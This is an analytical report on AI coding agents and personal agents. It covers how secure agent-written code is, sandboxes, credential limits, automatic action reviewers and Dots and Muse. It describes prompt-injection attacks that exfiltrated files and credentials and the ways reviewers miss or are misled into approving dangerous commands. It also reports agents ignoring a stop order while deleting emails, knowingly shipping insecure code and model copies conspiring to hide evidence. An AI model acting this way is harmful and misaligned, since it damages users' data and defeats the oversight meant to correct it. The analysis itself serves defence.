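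About two weeks after the town hall, OpenAI described a product that already worked this way. Lopopolo (2026) writes in *Harness engineering* that Codex wrote every line of it, including the tests. In five months, a team that grew from three engineers to seven merged about 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes to shared code), and the codebase reached about a million lines. People could review the changes but did not have to, and agents did almost all the reviewing. At the team's average of 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, each engineer would have had to read roughly 2,300 lines a day to cover everything.

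Hundreds of OpenAI employees used the product, and Lopopolo thought the approach had worked well so far. But the agents copied whatever patterns they found in the code, including bad ones. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", and later they gave that job to agents too. Lopopolo did not know whether the design would stay coherent over years, and he gave no figures on security holes.

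The evidence on how much agent-written code people read is mostly anecdotal. Every's *Inside OpenAI’s race to redesign software development* describes an OpenAI data team that receives five to ten times as many pull requests as a year earlier. When something breaks, the person who submitted the code often can't help because they don't fully understand it. On another OpenAI team, people still look at every pull request after an AI reviewer has checked it. In Every's *Transcript*, an interview from February 2026, Andrew Ambrosino of the Codex team complains that "there's so much code to review now". Outside OpenAI, Deng and colleagues collected 9,041 applications that agents had written almost entirely. The median application had 8,254 lines and took just over eight days to finish, which leaves little time for reading.

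### Code that works but is insecure

Vibe coding means describing a program in ordinary language and accepting an agent's code with little or no review. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measures the risk with 186 tasks from real open-source projects. Each task is based on a feature that a programmer wrote with a security hole, which somebody later fixed. The researchers went back to the version before the fix, removed the feature and asked an agent to write it again. The request described what the feature should do but did not mention the hole. They then ran separate tests to check whether the code worked and whether it was secure.

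Researchers tested four models in three agent frameworks. Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent framework wrote working code most often, on 57% of tasks, but its code was both working and secure on only 11.8%. About four in five of its working solutions were insecure. One was a password check for Django, a widely used toolkit for building websites. The agent's version returned an answer immediately in some cases where the secure version deliberately takes as long as usual. An attacker can measure the difference and work out which usernames exist, but anyone who tests the login page sees it working properly.

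These tasks are harder than ordinary programming because Zhao and colleagues chose features that a human had got wrong, so the original programmers would have scored zero on security. The benchmark therefore can't show that agents write less secure code than people, or how often everyday code has security flaws.

Endor Labs, which sells software security tools, has run newer agents on an extended version of the same benchmark. The table combines results from Endor Labs' *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* and Compagna's (2026) *Fable 5.1 takes the top spot* and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*. The last column is the difference between the other two.

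| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Works but is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4 | 45.3% | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 73.7% | 14.5% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 41.3% |
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 49.8% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 62.6% | 22.4% | 40.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 47.5% |
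| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 48.0% |

Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* puts the uncertainty at two or three percentage points. Even so, the newest models are clearly better, with about 43% of Fable 5.1's working solutions secure, compared with about 13% of Sonnet 4's. The figures in the last column have not fallen, however, because much of the progress comes from code that would once have failed and now works but has a security hole. Users notice broken code and send it back, but they are likely to accept working code, so the newer models leave at least as many hidden faults per hundred tasks as the oldest one did.

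Tests of whether code works don't show whether it is secure. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, notes that someone would have to check all 156 of Fable 5.1's working solutions to find the 67 secure ones. Assuming half an hour per solution at $100 an hour, the review would cost about $7,800, compared with $672 for the agent's work. Haynes's employer profits from that conclusion, but the argument doesn't depend on his exact figures, because the cost of generating code is falling while people read no faster than before.

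Other tests show a similar gap. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI coding models make working code, not secure code*, reports a study of four models on 200 tasks, paid for by the security company Checkmarx. Between 83% and 95% of the answers worked, but only 24% to 36% worked and also avoided the flaw being tested. Trent (2026), in *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)*, reports that the average security pass rate in tests by Veracode, another security company, rose only from 55% to 56% in a year. That average covers more than 100 models, so it is a poor measure of the best ones.

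### Holes in live applications

Deng and colleagues audited 200 publicly accessible web applications from their collection, using AI to find possible security holes and two human experts to confirm them. They found 1,186 holes in 182 of the applications. About two-thirds of the holes were of high or critical severity. One application, for a healthcare provider, exposed a large amount of customer information.

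More than half of the holes broke a security rule that the user had never stated, such as that the server must check whether someone may see a record. The user usually sees no difference when such a check is missing. Another 50 holes came from unfinished work. In one application, the agent wrote a login that let in anyone who gave a registered email address, and left a note to add the password check later. The application went live without that check.

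Deng and colleagues sampled only open-source projects, which may include neglected hobby projects where a security hole harms nobody. They did not audit human-written applications for comparison. They also didn't measure how long the holes had existed, so their study supports Altman's claim that faults go unnoticed, but not that they stay hidden for "weeks or months".

In a second experiment, they restored the project behind each of 70 holes to its state before the hole appeared, then asked an agent for the same feature again. They made each request three times under each of eight conditions.

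| Condition | Runs in which the hole came back |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, the weakest model | 39.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, the middle model | 25.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model | 26.2% |
| Terra, with a request for code "ready for production" | 11.0% |
| Terra, with added security instructions | 11.9% |
| Terra, with a detailed technical request | 45.7% |

Greater capability helped up to a point, but changing a few words in the request made more difference than moving from Terra to Sol. The detailed request produced the worst results, apparently because the agent followed it literally and used less of its own judgement. In about a fifth of the runs where the security hole came back, the agent had recognised the risk and delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or a comment that protects only users who read it.

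### AI reviewers that find what people miss

The same models are good at finding bugs when someone asks them to. Sottiaux told Every that he has Codex pick a random file several times a day and search it for a subtle bug. It often finds bugs in parts of the program that rarely run, including some he "would have never found" himself.

OpenAI has also built a scanner called Codex Security. In one month it examined more than 1.2 million changes to outside projects and identified over 10,000 high-severity problems, according to Techzine's *OpenAI unveils Codex Security to detect vulnerabilities in AI code*. No human team could have read 1.2 million changes in a month. The count of high-severity problems is OpenAI's own, and some of them may turn out to be harmless. Fourteen findings have entries in CVE, a public register of known vulnerabilities.

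Vals AI's *CyberBench v1.1* (2026) tests whether models can find and patch security bugs. The best model scored about 80% in November, and GPT-6 Sol scored 78%. These scores aren't directly comparable with those for writing secure features, because the tasks differ. Still, together with the replay experiment, they suggest that models can do better on security than they do when their task is to build something. A separate review only for security should therefore catch many of the holes. The separation matters because when Zhao and colleagues told Claude 4 Sonnet which type of weakness to avoid as it wrote, the share of solutions that both worked and were secure rose only from 11.8% to 15.1%.

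Attackers can use these abilities too. Schneier on Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.5 is as Good as Mythos at Finding Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute found GPT-5.5, a generally available model, comparable to Anthropic's Claude Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. The Decoder's *OpenAI developer warns the "tireless eagle eyes of a million models"* reports that roon has urged people to remove exposed passwords and keys from public websites before "a million models come looking". Easier searching may leave fewer holes open for months. Whether this makes anyone safer depends on who searches first, and a company that scans its code before release can search before attackers do.

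### A misaligned model that behaves normally

During 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that some of their agents had gone beyond the limits set for them, but those are the cases that people noticed. Altman was worried about a model whose work looks fine, and there is no equivalent of the 200 audited applications for that problem. A researcher can confirm a security hole by showing that an attack works, but no comparable test can confirm that a model has no hidden aims, because a well-aligned model and a misaligned one that is behaving well may produce the same code.

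Results alone may not show how a model reached them, even when nothing sinister is going on. In Compagna's tests, Opus 5 at first appeared more secure than Fable 5.1, by 46.4% to 41.3%. Endor Labs then examined the records of the agents' work and removed solutions that reproduced a published fix, mostly recalled from the model's training. Opus 5 then trailed by 32.4% to 37.4%. Remembering a fix is not a sign of hostile aims, and many users would be glad of it. But checking only whether the code passed its tests could not have revealed which solutions reproduced a published fix.

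A second copy of a model is also a weaker check on misalignment than on carelessness. It may catch a careless mistake because it has a different job, but if the model has a hidden aim, both copies may share it. OpenAI has reported copies trying to enlist each other in hiding evidence. A model from another company is a better reviewer because models differ in their blind spots. In an early round of Endor Labs' tests, 22 tasks were each solved securely by only one of 13 combinations of agent and model.

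### Does more capability justify more trust?

Users have good reason to trust more capable agents to write code that works. In Endor Labs' tests of Claude Code, the share of tasks without a working solution fell from about 55% with Sonnet 4 to 13% with Fable 5.1. A user would see the agent fail about a quarter as often and conclude that it had become more reliable. Over the same period, the share of tasks that ended in working but insecure code rose from 39% to 50%. The user would come to trust the agent more on security too, even though seeing that code works is no evidence that it is secure.

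The amount of code also matters. By Haynes's figures, the insecure share of working solutions recently fell from about 70% to 58% in one generation of models. If the amount of working code grew by about a fifth, there would be as much insecure code as before, and pull requests from OpenAI's data team increased at least fivefold. Ordinary code surely has fewer holes than the solutions to these tasks, but if its rate falls by a similar proportion, the same growth would cancel that improvement too.

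AI review could change this, because companies can increase it as fast as they increase their output of code. If they do, more capable AI could leave fewer hidden holes even though people read less of the code. But companies have to pay for that review and act on what it finds, and customers who see only a working product cannot easily tell whether a company has done so.

Misalignment is harder to detect in a more capable model. Such a model can complete longer tasks without its user following the work, and it may be better at recognising what its reviewers expect to see. Its good conduct on ordinary work would then be weaker evidence of its aims, at the time when users relied on that conduct most.

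## Security infrastructure: what Altman found missing and what exists

Altman's fourth premise, that nobody has built the infrastructure to catch agents' failures, was already partly wrong in January 2026. Codex had a working sandbox on macOS and Linux, but it lacked a comfortable setting between answering every approval prompt and switching off all the safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both introduced such a setting within months. There has been much less progress on hidden faults and on the shared defences Altman seemed to want when he talked about fire codes.

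Altman never said what the infrastructure would consist of, but the incidents suggest that it has five jobs:

1. Confine the agent, so that it can change only what its task requires.
2. Limit its credentials, so that a misused password opens very little.
3. Record what the agent did and what the user had asked for.
4. Undo damage.
5. Review risky actions before they happen.

These jobs overlap. A network block, a narrower token, an alert reviewer or a delay before deletion could each have saved PocketOS's database.

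Anthropic wrote in *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services, and that such access is now routine. The company says better models and safeguards have made failures less likely, but the damage one failure could do keeps growing.

### Confinement

Altman probably had a sandbox available when he turned on full access. He said this happened with the first version of the Codex app, which came out for macOS in February. The Windows version followed on 4 March with what OpenAI called "the first Windows-native agent sandbox", according to TechRadar's *OpenAI releases a Windows version of Codex coding app*.

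Codex had no Windows sandbox when Wiesen joined its engineering team in September 2025. Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, including those that only read files, or turn on full access. Anthropic cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84% by adding a sandbox.

macOS and Linux have suitable tools for building a sandbox. Windows has isolation tools too, but OpenAI considered three and rejected them all. AppContainer suits apps that know in advance what they will need, whereas a coding agent may use almost any program. Windows Sandbox creates a disposable virtual machine, which is secure but separate from the user's real project and tools, and the Home editions of Windows do not include it. The third option was to label the project folder as low-trust, so that a low-trust agent could write there but not elsewhere. Every other low-trust program on the computer could then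 have written there as well.

OpenAI's first prototype controlled file changes well. It created an extra identity for the sandbox, with permission to write only to the project folder and any other folders the user had listed. Windows then allowed a change only if both the user and the extra identity had permission to make it.

Blocking the network was harder, because firewall rules generally require administrator rights and OpenAI wanted to avoid asking for them. The prototype instead changed the settings that programs use to reach the internet so that they pointed to a dead address. A program that ignored those settings could still get through, so Wiesen describes the block as only "advisory".

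The final version asks for administrator rights during setup. It creates two Windows accounts and runs the agent's commands under one of them instead of the user's own account. Firewall rules block all outgoing traffic from one account but not from the other, which is used for commands that may go online. Because a new account cannot normally read another user's files, setup also grants both accounts access to the user's folder. The Windows sandbox therefore limits what an agent can change and send but, like the macOS and Linux versions, does little to stop it from reading secrets. As a fallback, OpenAI still offers a weaker sandbox that needs no administrator rights.

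Sandboxes can also fail while working as designed. Anthropic's Claude Cowork, an agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only approved addresses, including that of Anthropic's own service, which Cowork needs. An outsider reported that a malicious file could exploit this with hidden instructions and an attacker's access key. Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to the attacker's Anthropic account. The sandbox allowed the upload because the address was approved.

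Anthropic now blocks requests to its service from the virtual machine unless they carry the session's own token. The same problem can arise with any approved address, because permission to contact a website usually includes permission to upload to it.

Anthropic found that standard isolation tools held up across its products and that the failures were in parts it had built itself. This is a reason for some caution about Codex on Windows, where OpenAI had to assemble its own sandbox and has already fixed at least one flaw in it.

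Altman's own solution was to use a second laptop. OpenAI has since built the same separation into another product, its personal agents called Dots, each of which "has its own computer", according to the company's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026).

### Credentials and company settings

In February 2026, an Anthropic researcher tested whether an attacker could use Claude Code to steal credentials. The researcher sent an employee a phishing email with a prompt to paste into the program. The prompt mixed ordinary-looking setup steps with instructions to read the employee's cloud-computing credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude read and sent the credentials in 24 of 25 attempts.

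A reviewer that checks whether the user asked for an action would probably have allowed this one, because the user had requested it. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's environment, such as a network block or a rule that kept the agent from accessing the credentials, would have worked.

Cowork applies this lesson by keeping the user's passwords in the computer's password store, outside the virtual machine. The agent gets a token with limited permissions that lasts for one session. Cancelling that token does not affect the user's login.

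Companies can also take some choices away from their employees. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May, describes settings that the company's administrators enforce and staff cannot override. Its example allows only the `read-only` and `workspace-write` sandbox modes, which makes full access unavailable. Codex also has to use a stored index of web pages instead of the live web, and needs approval before it contacts an unfamiliar address.

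Such rules address Altman's first premise more directly than a warning does, because they stop users from turning the sandbox off, however annoyed or trusting they become. OpenAI can vary the rules by team, so it is unclear whether they would have applied to its chief executive. Someone using Codex at home has no administrator and can still turn everything off.

Whether an agent should use an employee's identity or have its own is less settled. When an agent uses an employee's login, other services may not be able to tell whether the agent or the employee acted. An agent with its own identity could have fewer permissions, and the company could revoke its access without locking out the employee. Anthropic considers the question open and thinks the answer may be a mix of both.

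In November, OpenAI described the protections it uses for persistent agents, which keep running between requests. *Securing persistent agents like OpenClaw at OpenAI* lists agent identity, the Codex sandbox, automatic review, monitoring, and trusted services that manage the agents from outside.

Official standards are at an early stage. In January, the month of Altman's town hall, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asked for information about securing AI agents, according to the security company Penligent. NIST was interested in the risks that arise when a model's output controls other software. It also has a project on agents' identity and authorisation. Six government agencies, led by Australia's cyber security centre, have issued guidance on adopting agents. None of this obliges a service like Railway to offer tokens with narrow permissions. A common identity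 standard could make that easier, since each service would otherwise have to devise its own way to recognise agents.

### Records and ways to undo damage

Ordinary security software can record that a program started or a file changed, but usually not why. Codex can export a fuller record that includes user prompts, approval decisions, the results of the agent's actions and the connections its network rules allowed or blocked. When security software at OpenAI flags something unusual, an AI model uses this record to assess whether it was expected behaviour, a harmless mistake or a real problem. The security team then reviews that assessment.

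Such records should help with faults that take weeks to surface, because investigators can trace a change back to the request that led to it. They are less useful for detecting faults in the first place. Anthropic notes that if hidden instructions lead an agent to send out private data, the log shows only a successful, authorised request.

Confining an agent can also make it harder to monitor. The virtual machine that contained Claude Cowork also prevented companies' security software from inspecting what the agent was doing. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards, but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

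In January, coding agents already had version control for undoing damage. Claude Code relies on it for edits inside the project folder, so users can inspect and reverse them later. Anthropic has since added a check before commands that could discard work not yet in the version history. Cowork can open a folder in a mode that lets the agent read and change files but not delete them.

Outside the user's computer, recovery depends on whether each service has a safeguard like Railway's 48-hour delay.

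### How automatic review works

Automatic review is the biggest change since Altman's town hall. Anthropic introduced it in Claude Code in March 2026, and OpenAI added it to Codex in April. In both products, it lets users avoid most approval prompts while keeping some checks.

In Codex, the agent still works inside the sandbox, and the reviewer considers only requests to go beyond it. Trębacz and colleagues explain that the agent doing the work has an incentive to treat a refusal as an obstacle, while the reviewer only judges the action. At launch, the reviewer was a version of GPT-5.4 that reasoned only briefly about each request.

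According to OpenAI, the reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's visible updates, relevant commands and their results, and the proposed action, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. If it rejects the action, it explains why, and Codex tells the agent to find a safer method or ask the user, and not to use a workaround to get the same result.

Few requests reach a person. In OpenAI's example of 10,000 actions, the reviewer refused seven of the 720 that went beyond the sandbox. The agent found a safer way to continue in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times instead of three.

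Codex also ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. Without such a limit, an agent could keep trying until the reviewer made a mistake. Suppose a reviewer misses 10% of dangerous requests and judges each one independently. An agent would have a 27% chance of getting at least one through in three attempts, and an 88% chance in 20.

Claude Code's reviewer receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands, not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and left out the file and web content because it may contain hidden instructions. A separate check scans that content before the agent reads it and adds a warning if it looks like an attack.

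The disadvantage is that the reviewer may lack evidence of where a detail came from. If the agent tries to cancel a job whose name the user never mentioned, the reviewer cannot determine whether the agent looked up the name or made it up. Anthropic nevertheless found that its reviewer did worse on overeager actions when it received the extra material. Codex's reviewer receives the results of commands, which gives it more evidence but exposes it to any hostile text they contain. No published test isolates this difference, so it is unclear which design is better.

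### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Claude Code reviews actions in two stages. The first is a fast yes-or-no filter instructed to block when in doubt. Actions that pass go ahead. If the filter flags an action, the same model reviews it again and reasons about the case before deciding.

Anthropic tested the first stage alone and then both stages together:

| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
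|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, from 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, from 1,000 synthetic attempts to send out private data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage can release an action that the first flagged but cannot block one that the first passed, so adding it can only reduce false alarms and increase misses. It cuts the number of harmless actions wrongly blocked from 850 to 40 out of 10,000, and raises the number of overeager actions missed from about seven to 17 out of 100.

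Whether this trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common dangerous actions are. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 780 false alarms for each additional dangerous action it lets through. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, it prevents about 7,800. A false alarm usually does little harm, because the agent tries another method without involving the user. But a reviewer that blocked one harmless action in 12 would slow the agent down and tempt people to bypass review altogether. Bypassing it would remove the protection against the other 93% of overeager actions.

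In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "Clean up the PR" has not clearly agreed to overwriting the code's shared history. An attentive user would have an advantage over the reviewer in such cases because they know what they meant.

The 17% figure is also imprecise because it comes from only 52 actions, of which the reviewer missed about nine. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%.

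### What the other tests found

Codex's reviewer refused 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions in OpenAI's tests. In the prompt injection tests, it refused 99.3% of attempts to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data, but only 90.2% when other categories, such as destructive deletions, were included. Trębacz and colleagues say many of the additional misses were too minor to need blocking.

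Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested Claude Code by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about what the reviewer was protecting, including whether a code repository was public. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the improved reviewer caught about half of those it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all of Apollo's attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

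Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a more difficult test in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, giving Claude Code 128 tasks that made the user's aim clear but deliberately left the permitted scope or risk ambiguous. They judged 253 of the agent's actions individually and found that automatic review missed 81% of the dangerous ones.

| Automatic review | Dangerous actions in the test | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
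| Codex, April | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| Codex, April | Synthetic prompt injection, three types of attack | 0.7% |
| Claude Code, March | Real overeager actions | 17% |
| Claude Code, April | Actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | 81% |
| Claude Code, August | Commands shown to 1,053 paid testers | 11% |
| Claude Code, August | Apollo's attacks, after improvements | 7% |

The two products cannot be ranked by these figures, because the tests used different actions. Ji and colleagues say that their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, since they chose much harder cases, and Anthropic has changed the reviewer since April. But people often give agents vague instructions, and those will be the hardest to judge for a reviewer that has to infer what the user has allowed.

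Suppose a reviewer checks every dangerous action by the illustrative agent, which otherwise has a 53% chance of causing at least one disaster in a year. A miss rate of 11% would reduce that chance to about 8%, but a miss rate of 81% would reduce it only to about 46%. The same product could therefore protect users well or hardly at all, depending on how clearly they describe their tasks.

Trębacz and colleagues warn that automatic review "should not be treated as a guarantee of security". OpenAI's own testers found ways to mislead it into approving commands. Trębacz and colleagues also do not claim that it protects against a model that hides its aims, because such a model could make a harmful request sound innocent or do its damage inside the sandbox. Automatic review therefore does little about the misalignment in Altman's third premise. It also does not check the software an agent writes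 for security holes.

Willison describes an attack that he doubts any reviewer of this kind could stop. A software package might include instructions for the agent to fetch some files with a second program before running the tests. That second program could be malicious, but the command would look like a normal part of the job. The newest models have also proved very good at finding ways through firewalls when they treat the source of their instructions as trusted. He therefore wants to find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

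### From option to default

In March, Anthropic recommended automatic review mainly to people who would otherwise bypass permissions. It said the feature was not a replacement for careful human review of high-stakes systems. By August, Anthropic had made it the default, but still advised users to check for themselves any important changes to live systems.

According to Anthropic, automatic review became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans on 14 August. Large organisations on the Enterprise plan, and customers who used Claude through cloud providers, still had to turn it on. Anthropic also stopped charging subscribers for the extra computing the reviews required. On 22 October it announced that automatic review would become the default in most other Claude apps the following week. Many users of those apps are not programmers and could not be expected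 to judge a command in an approval prompt.

Anthropic supported the August decision with the study of paid testers and its data from flagged sessions. In those sessions, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than with automatic review (2.4%). Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic examined.

The comparison includes only flagged sessions from users who had agreed to let Anthropic analyse their data, so it does not show how often serious harm happens in ordinary use. If the safety systems flagged automatic sessions for milder problems, the 2.4% would also make automatic review look better than it was. Anthropic gave no equivalent figure for sessions with permissions bypassed, which would be more relevant to Altman's choice between approving everything automatically and using some form of review.

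The new default protects people who never open the settings menu. It does less for those who had already chosen to bypass permissions, as happened in a quarter of interactive sessions. People who had set a different default might get one invitation to switch, and defaults pinned by a user or administrator did not change. When people use automatic review, Claude Code also sets aside their broadest rules, such as those allowing every Python command, because these could let the most dangerous commands run without review.

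Anthropic also has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. It reports that business users who adopted automatic review submitted about 25% more code changes. That helps its customers but leaves them with more code to check for hidden security holes.

Codex still offers automatic review as an option. By the end of April, it accounted for most of OpenAI's internal use of the desktop app, measured by the amount of text the models processed.

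### Which gaps have closed

Altman gave an agent full access because he was tired of approving its commands. That problem has largely been solved. Users can now keep the sandbox and let a second model handle requests that go beyond it, and Windows users have a proper sandbox too. For ordinary coding on a personal computer, the missing infrastructure took a few months to build, which supports Altman's view in January that somebody could build it.

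Credentials and records have improved mainly for companies with security staff, who can restrict agents centrally and investigate what they did. Individuals rely on default settings and the protections each online service provides. The "new kind of security or data access paradigm" that Altman asked for in February does not yet exist, because the most useful agents still need access to accounts that can send messages, spend money or delete data.

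Users can also still give agents full access. OpenAI released automatic review in April, but when users lost their files in July, the usual cause was an agent running with full access and without the sandbox or automatic review. Altman's premise that the security infrastructure is missing therefore needs a small correction for coding agents, since much of it exists but protects only the users who leave it on.

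Automatic review could also make some failures more widespread. People who approve commands carelessly make different mistakes at different times, but a weakness in one company's reviewer affects every session that depends on it. An attacker who found such a weakness could use it against many users before anyone noticed. Once the company knew, it could fix the reviewer for all of them at once, which it cannot do with people's habits.

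## Personal agents and who is responsible for the risk

Personal agents give anyone with an email account the choice that Altman faced. A personal agent runs errands for its user, such as answering messages and shopping, and needs access to the user's accounts to do so.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, first called Clawdbot, made this kind of agent famous in January and February 2026. *OpenAI launches Codex app* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenClaw's creator, independent developer Peter Steinberger, says he built all of it with Codex. OpenClaw can open files and run programs on a user's computer, and it can use any website where the browser is already signed in, which for most people includes their email.

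At Cisco's summit, Altman said that code was powerful, but much more powerful when combined with general computer use. He expected people to work this way in every kind of office job, so he thought OpenClaw was not a fad. In Sozai's transcript, he praises it for combining many ideas in a way that felt "usable and real". That probably best explains why it spread, since capable models, browsers and saved logins already existed. OpenClaw also got publicity from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that grew out of it, though Altman was less sure that Moltbook would last.

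Altman gave a mild example of what can go wrong. He wanted an agent to read Slack, a workplace messaging service, for him. An agent could do this through the website, but it marked messages as read, which disrupted how he kept track of them. He suggested that agents might need their own accounts.

A worse accident followed in February. An OpenClaw agent used by Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, began deleting her emails in bulk even though she told it to stop, according to *Ensuring proper AI security controls* (Lambert, 2026). Lambert's account is second-hand and links to a TechBriefly news report, which put the number of deleted emails at 200. It is unclear whether Yue got them back.

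Lambert argues that an instruction to the model is a poor safeguard, because the model weighs it against everything else it has learned. The instruction may also be lost, since the program may condense the earlier parts of a conversation that grows too long. So when he built his own assistant, he put the controls in the program around the model. An email agent built this way could block every deletion until the user confirmed it, regardless of the model's output.

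### Dots and Muse

Meta launched its personal agent, Muse, in the United States on 8 September 2026. OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, which it describes in *Introducing dots* as "always-on agents built to handle everything". Each dot has its own computer and browser on OpenAI's servers and can connect to more than 4,000 apps, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*.

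Once a user has connected an app, a dot reads it in the background and looks for ways to help. *Who OpenAI's always-on agents work for* (Reynar, 2026) repeats OpenAI's example of a tester who forgot to send an invoice. His dot noticed, prepared the invoice and sent it after he approved. In OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television its user recently bought is now $300 cheaper, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request if the user agrees.

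In both examples, the agent found the task on its own. Overeager actions are harder to define here because the user had not asked for anything. An automatic reviewer that checks each action against the user's request would have little to compare it with.

OpenAI therefore relies on general rules about types of action. The table combines Keverenge's account with the help pages quoted in Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026).

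| What a dot does | What the user has to do |
|---|---|
| Reads connected apps in the background, with tools that cannot change anything | Nothing, after connecting the app |
| Opens a new website | Approve it, if the setting is "Always ask" |
| Signs in with a saved password | Approve once; the dot stays signed in until the session expires |
| Makes a payment or booking | Approve it |
| Changes a password or transfers money | Take over and do it personally |

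Users can add Custom Rules that require approval for particular actions or block them. OpenAI also runs a separate check before dots act.

These limits are much tighter than those on Codex with full access, and the limit in the last row applies whatever the user prefers. The remaining weaknesses are ones that coding agents share. The website setting has an "Always allow" option, which OpenAI says "is not recommended", but people who tire of prompts will presumably choose it anyway. One approved sign-in can cover many later visits. Background reading cannot delete or send anything, but it exposes the dot to prompt injection, which might influence what it later proposes to do. Xcelcor quotes OpenAI as saying that its defences reduce this risk "but they do not eliminate it".

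Muse works in a similar way. It plans a task, such as sending an email or finding a bargain, and carries out the plan once the user authorises it, according to Schenck (2026) in *Meta tackles agentic AI with the launch of Muse*. Muse runs in a private virtual machine, and a second agent called Sentinel is supposed to stop it from doing anything online that the user has not approved. Gangwar (2026), in *Meta wants you to trust its Muse AI with your calendar*, reported before the launch that Muse would also track spending in users' bank accounts.

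Meta launched Muse in the European Union on 7 December. GeekRadar's *Meta’s Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) describes three decisions for users there: what Muse may read for a task, whether Meta may use conversations to improve its models, and whether Muse may send an email or make a purchase. Separating reading from acting is a sensible use of least privilege, because many errands only require reading.

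Both companies still depend on the approval prompt, the safeguard that Altman gave up after two hours. It should work better for purchases, because most people buy far fewer things in a day than a coding agent runs commands, and "Buy this television for $700" is easier to judge than a line of code. But the people in Yan's experiment also read plain descriptions, and they approved about 40% of the actions that went beyond what they asked for.

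### Pressure to adopt

At the town hall, Altman said the pressure to adopt agents was one reason people would stop thinking about the risks. Eight days later, at the Cisco summit, he added to that pressure by saying that companies that could not adopt "AI co-workers" very quickly "will be at a huge disadvantage", as quoted in PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Says Full AI Companies Are Possible*. He wanted businesses to be able to adopt the new tools without years of internal argument over access.

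This is the best evidence for the charge that Altman warns about what he sells. He was still relying on his two laptops, so he was urging companies to move quickly towards a technology he had not yet made safe for his own use. At the town hall, he had also presented the missing infrastructure as a business opportunity for somebody else, although OpenAI was selling the product that needed it.

OpenAI had released the Codex app the day before the Cisco talk, and Nolan describes an increasingly fierce contest with Anthropic and Google for developers. More than a million developers had used Codex in the previous month. Competition in personal agents was just as close, with Dots arriving three weeks after Muse. As Keverenge (2026) points out in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, personal subscribers at first needed a plan that cost at least $100 a month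 to use Dots, while Muse was free. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month.

Altman told Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, that OpenAI had limited the first release because Dots needed a lot of computing power and to let the company and its users learn how people really used them. That learning period lasted about nine weeks, which is long enough to find common problems but not rare disasters.

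Altman can reasonably be defended. Many executives would have kept quiet about breaking their own security rule, and his candour showed developers how quickly good intentions fail. Within three months, OpenAI released automatic review, which dealt with the annoyance he had described. His remark about disadvantage was also more careful than the headlines suggested. It concerned companies that are not "set up" to adopt agents, which they could fix by sorting out permissions and logins first. TechRadar's *Companies that are not set up to quickly adopt AI workers* quotes him as adding that adoption would take "a lot of work and some risk".

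OpenAI did not always put speed first. It delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns less than a day before launching Dots on an existing one, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*.

Altman's financial interest is a good reason to judge him by OpenAI's products instead of his speeches, though it doesn't make his warning false. OpenAI has only partly followed that warning in its products. It won't let a dot transfer money, but automatic review remains optional in Codex, and users can still turn on full access with one click.

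### The user, the vendor, the employer and the state

The case for holding users responsible is strongest with coding agents. Someone who runs Codex with full access typed a flag containing the word "dangerously" or picked the setting from a menu, and gave up a default that would have protected most of the computer. Only the user knows whether the laptop holds a toy project or a company's only customer records. The user also benefits from the time saved. If OpenAI had to pay for every deleted folder, people would have less reason to keep backups, and those who use full access sensibly on disposable machines would pay higher prices or lose the option.

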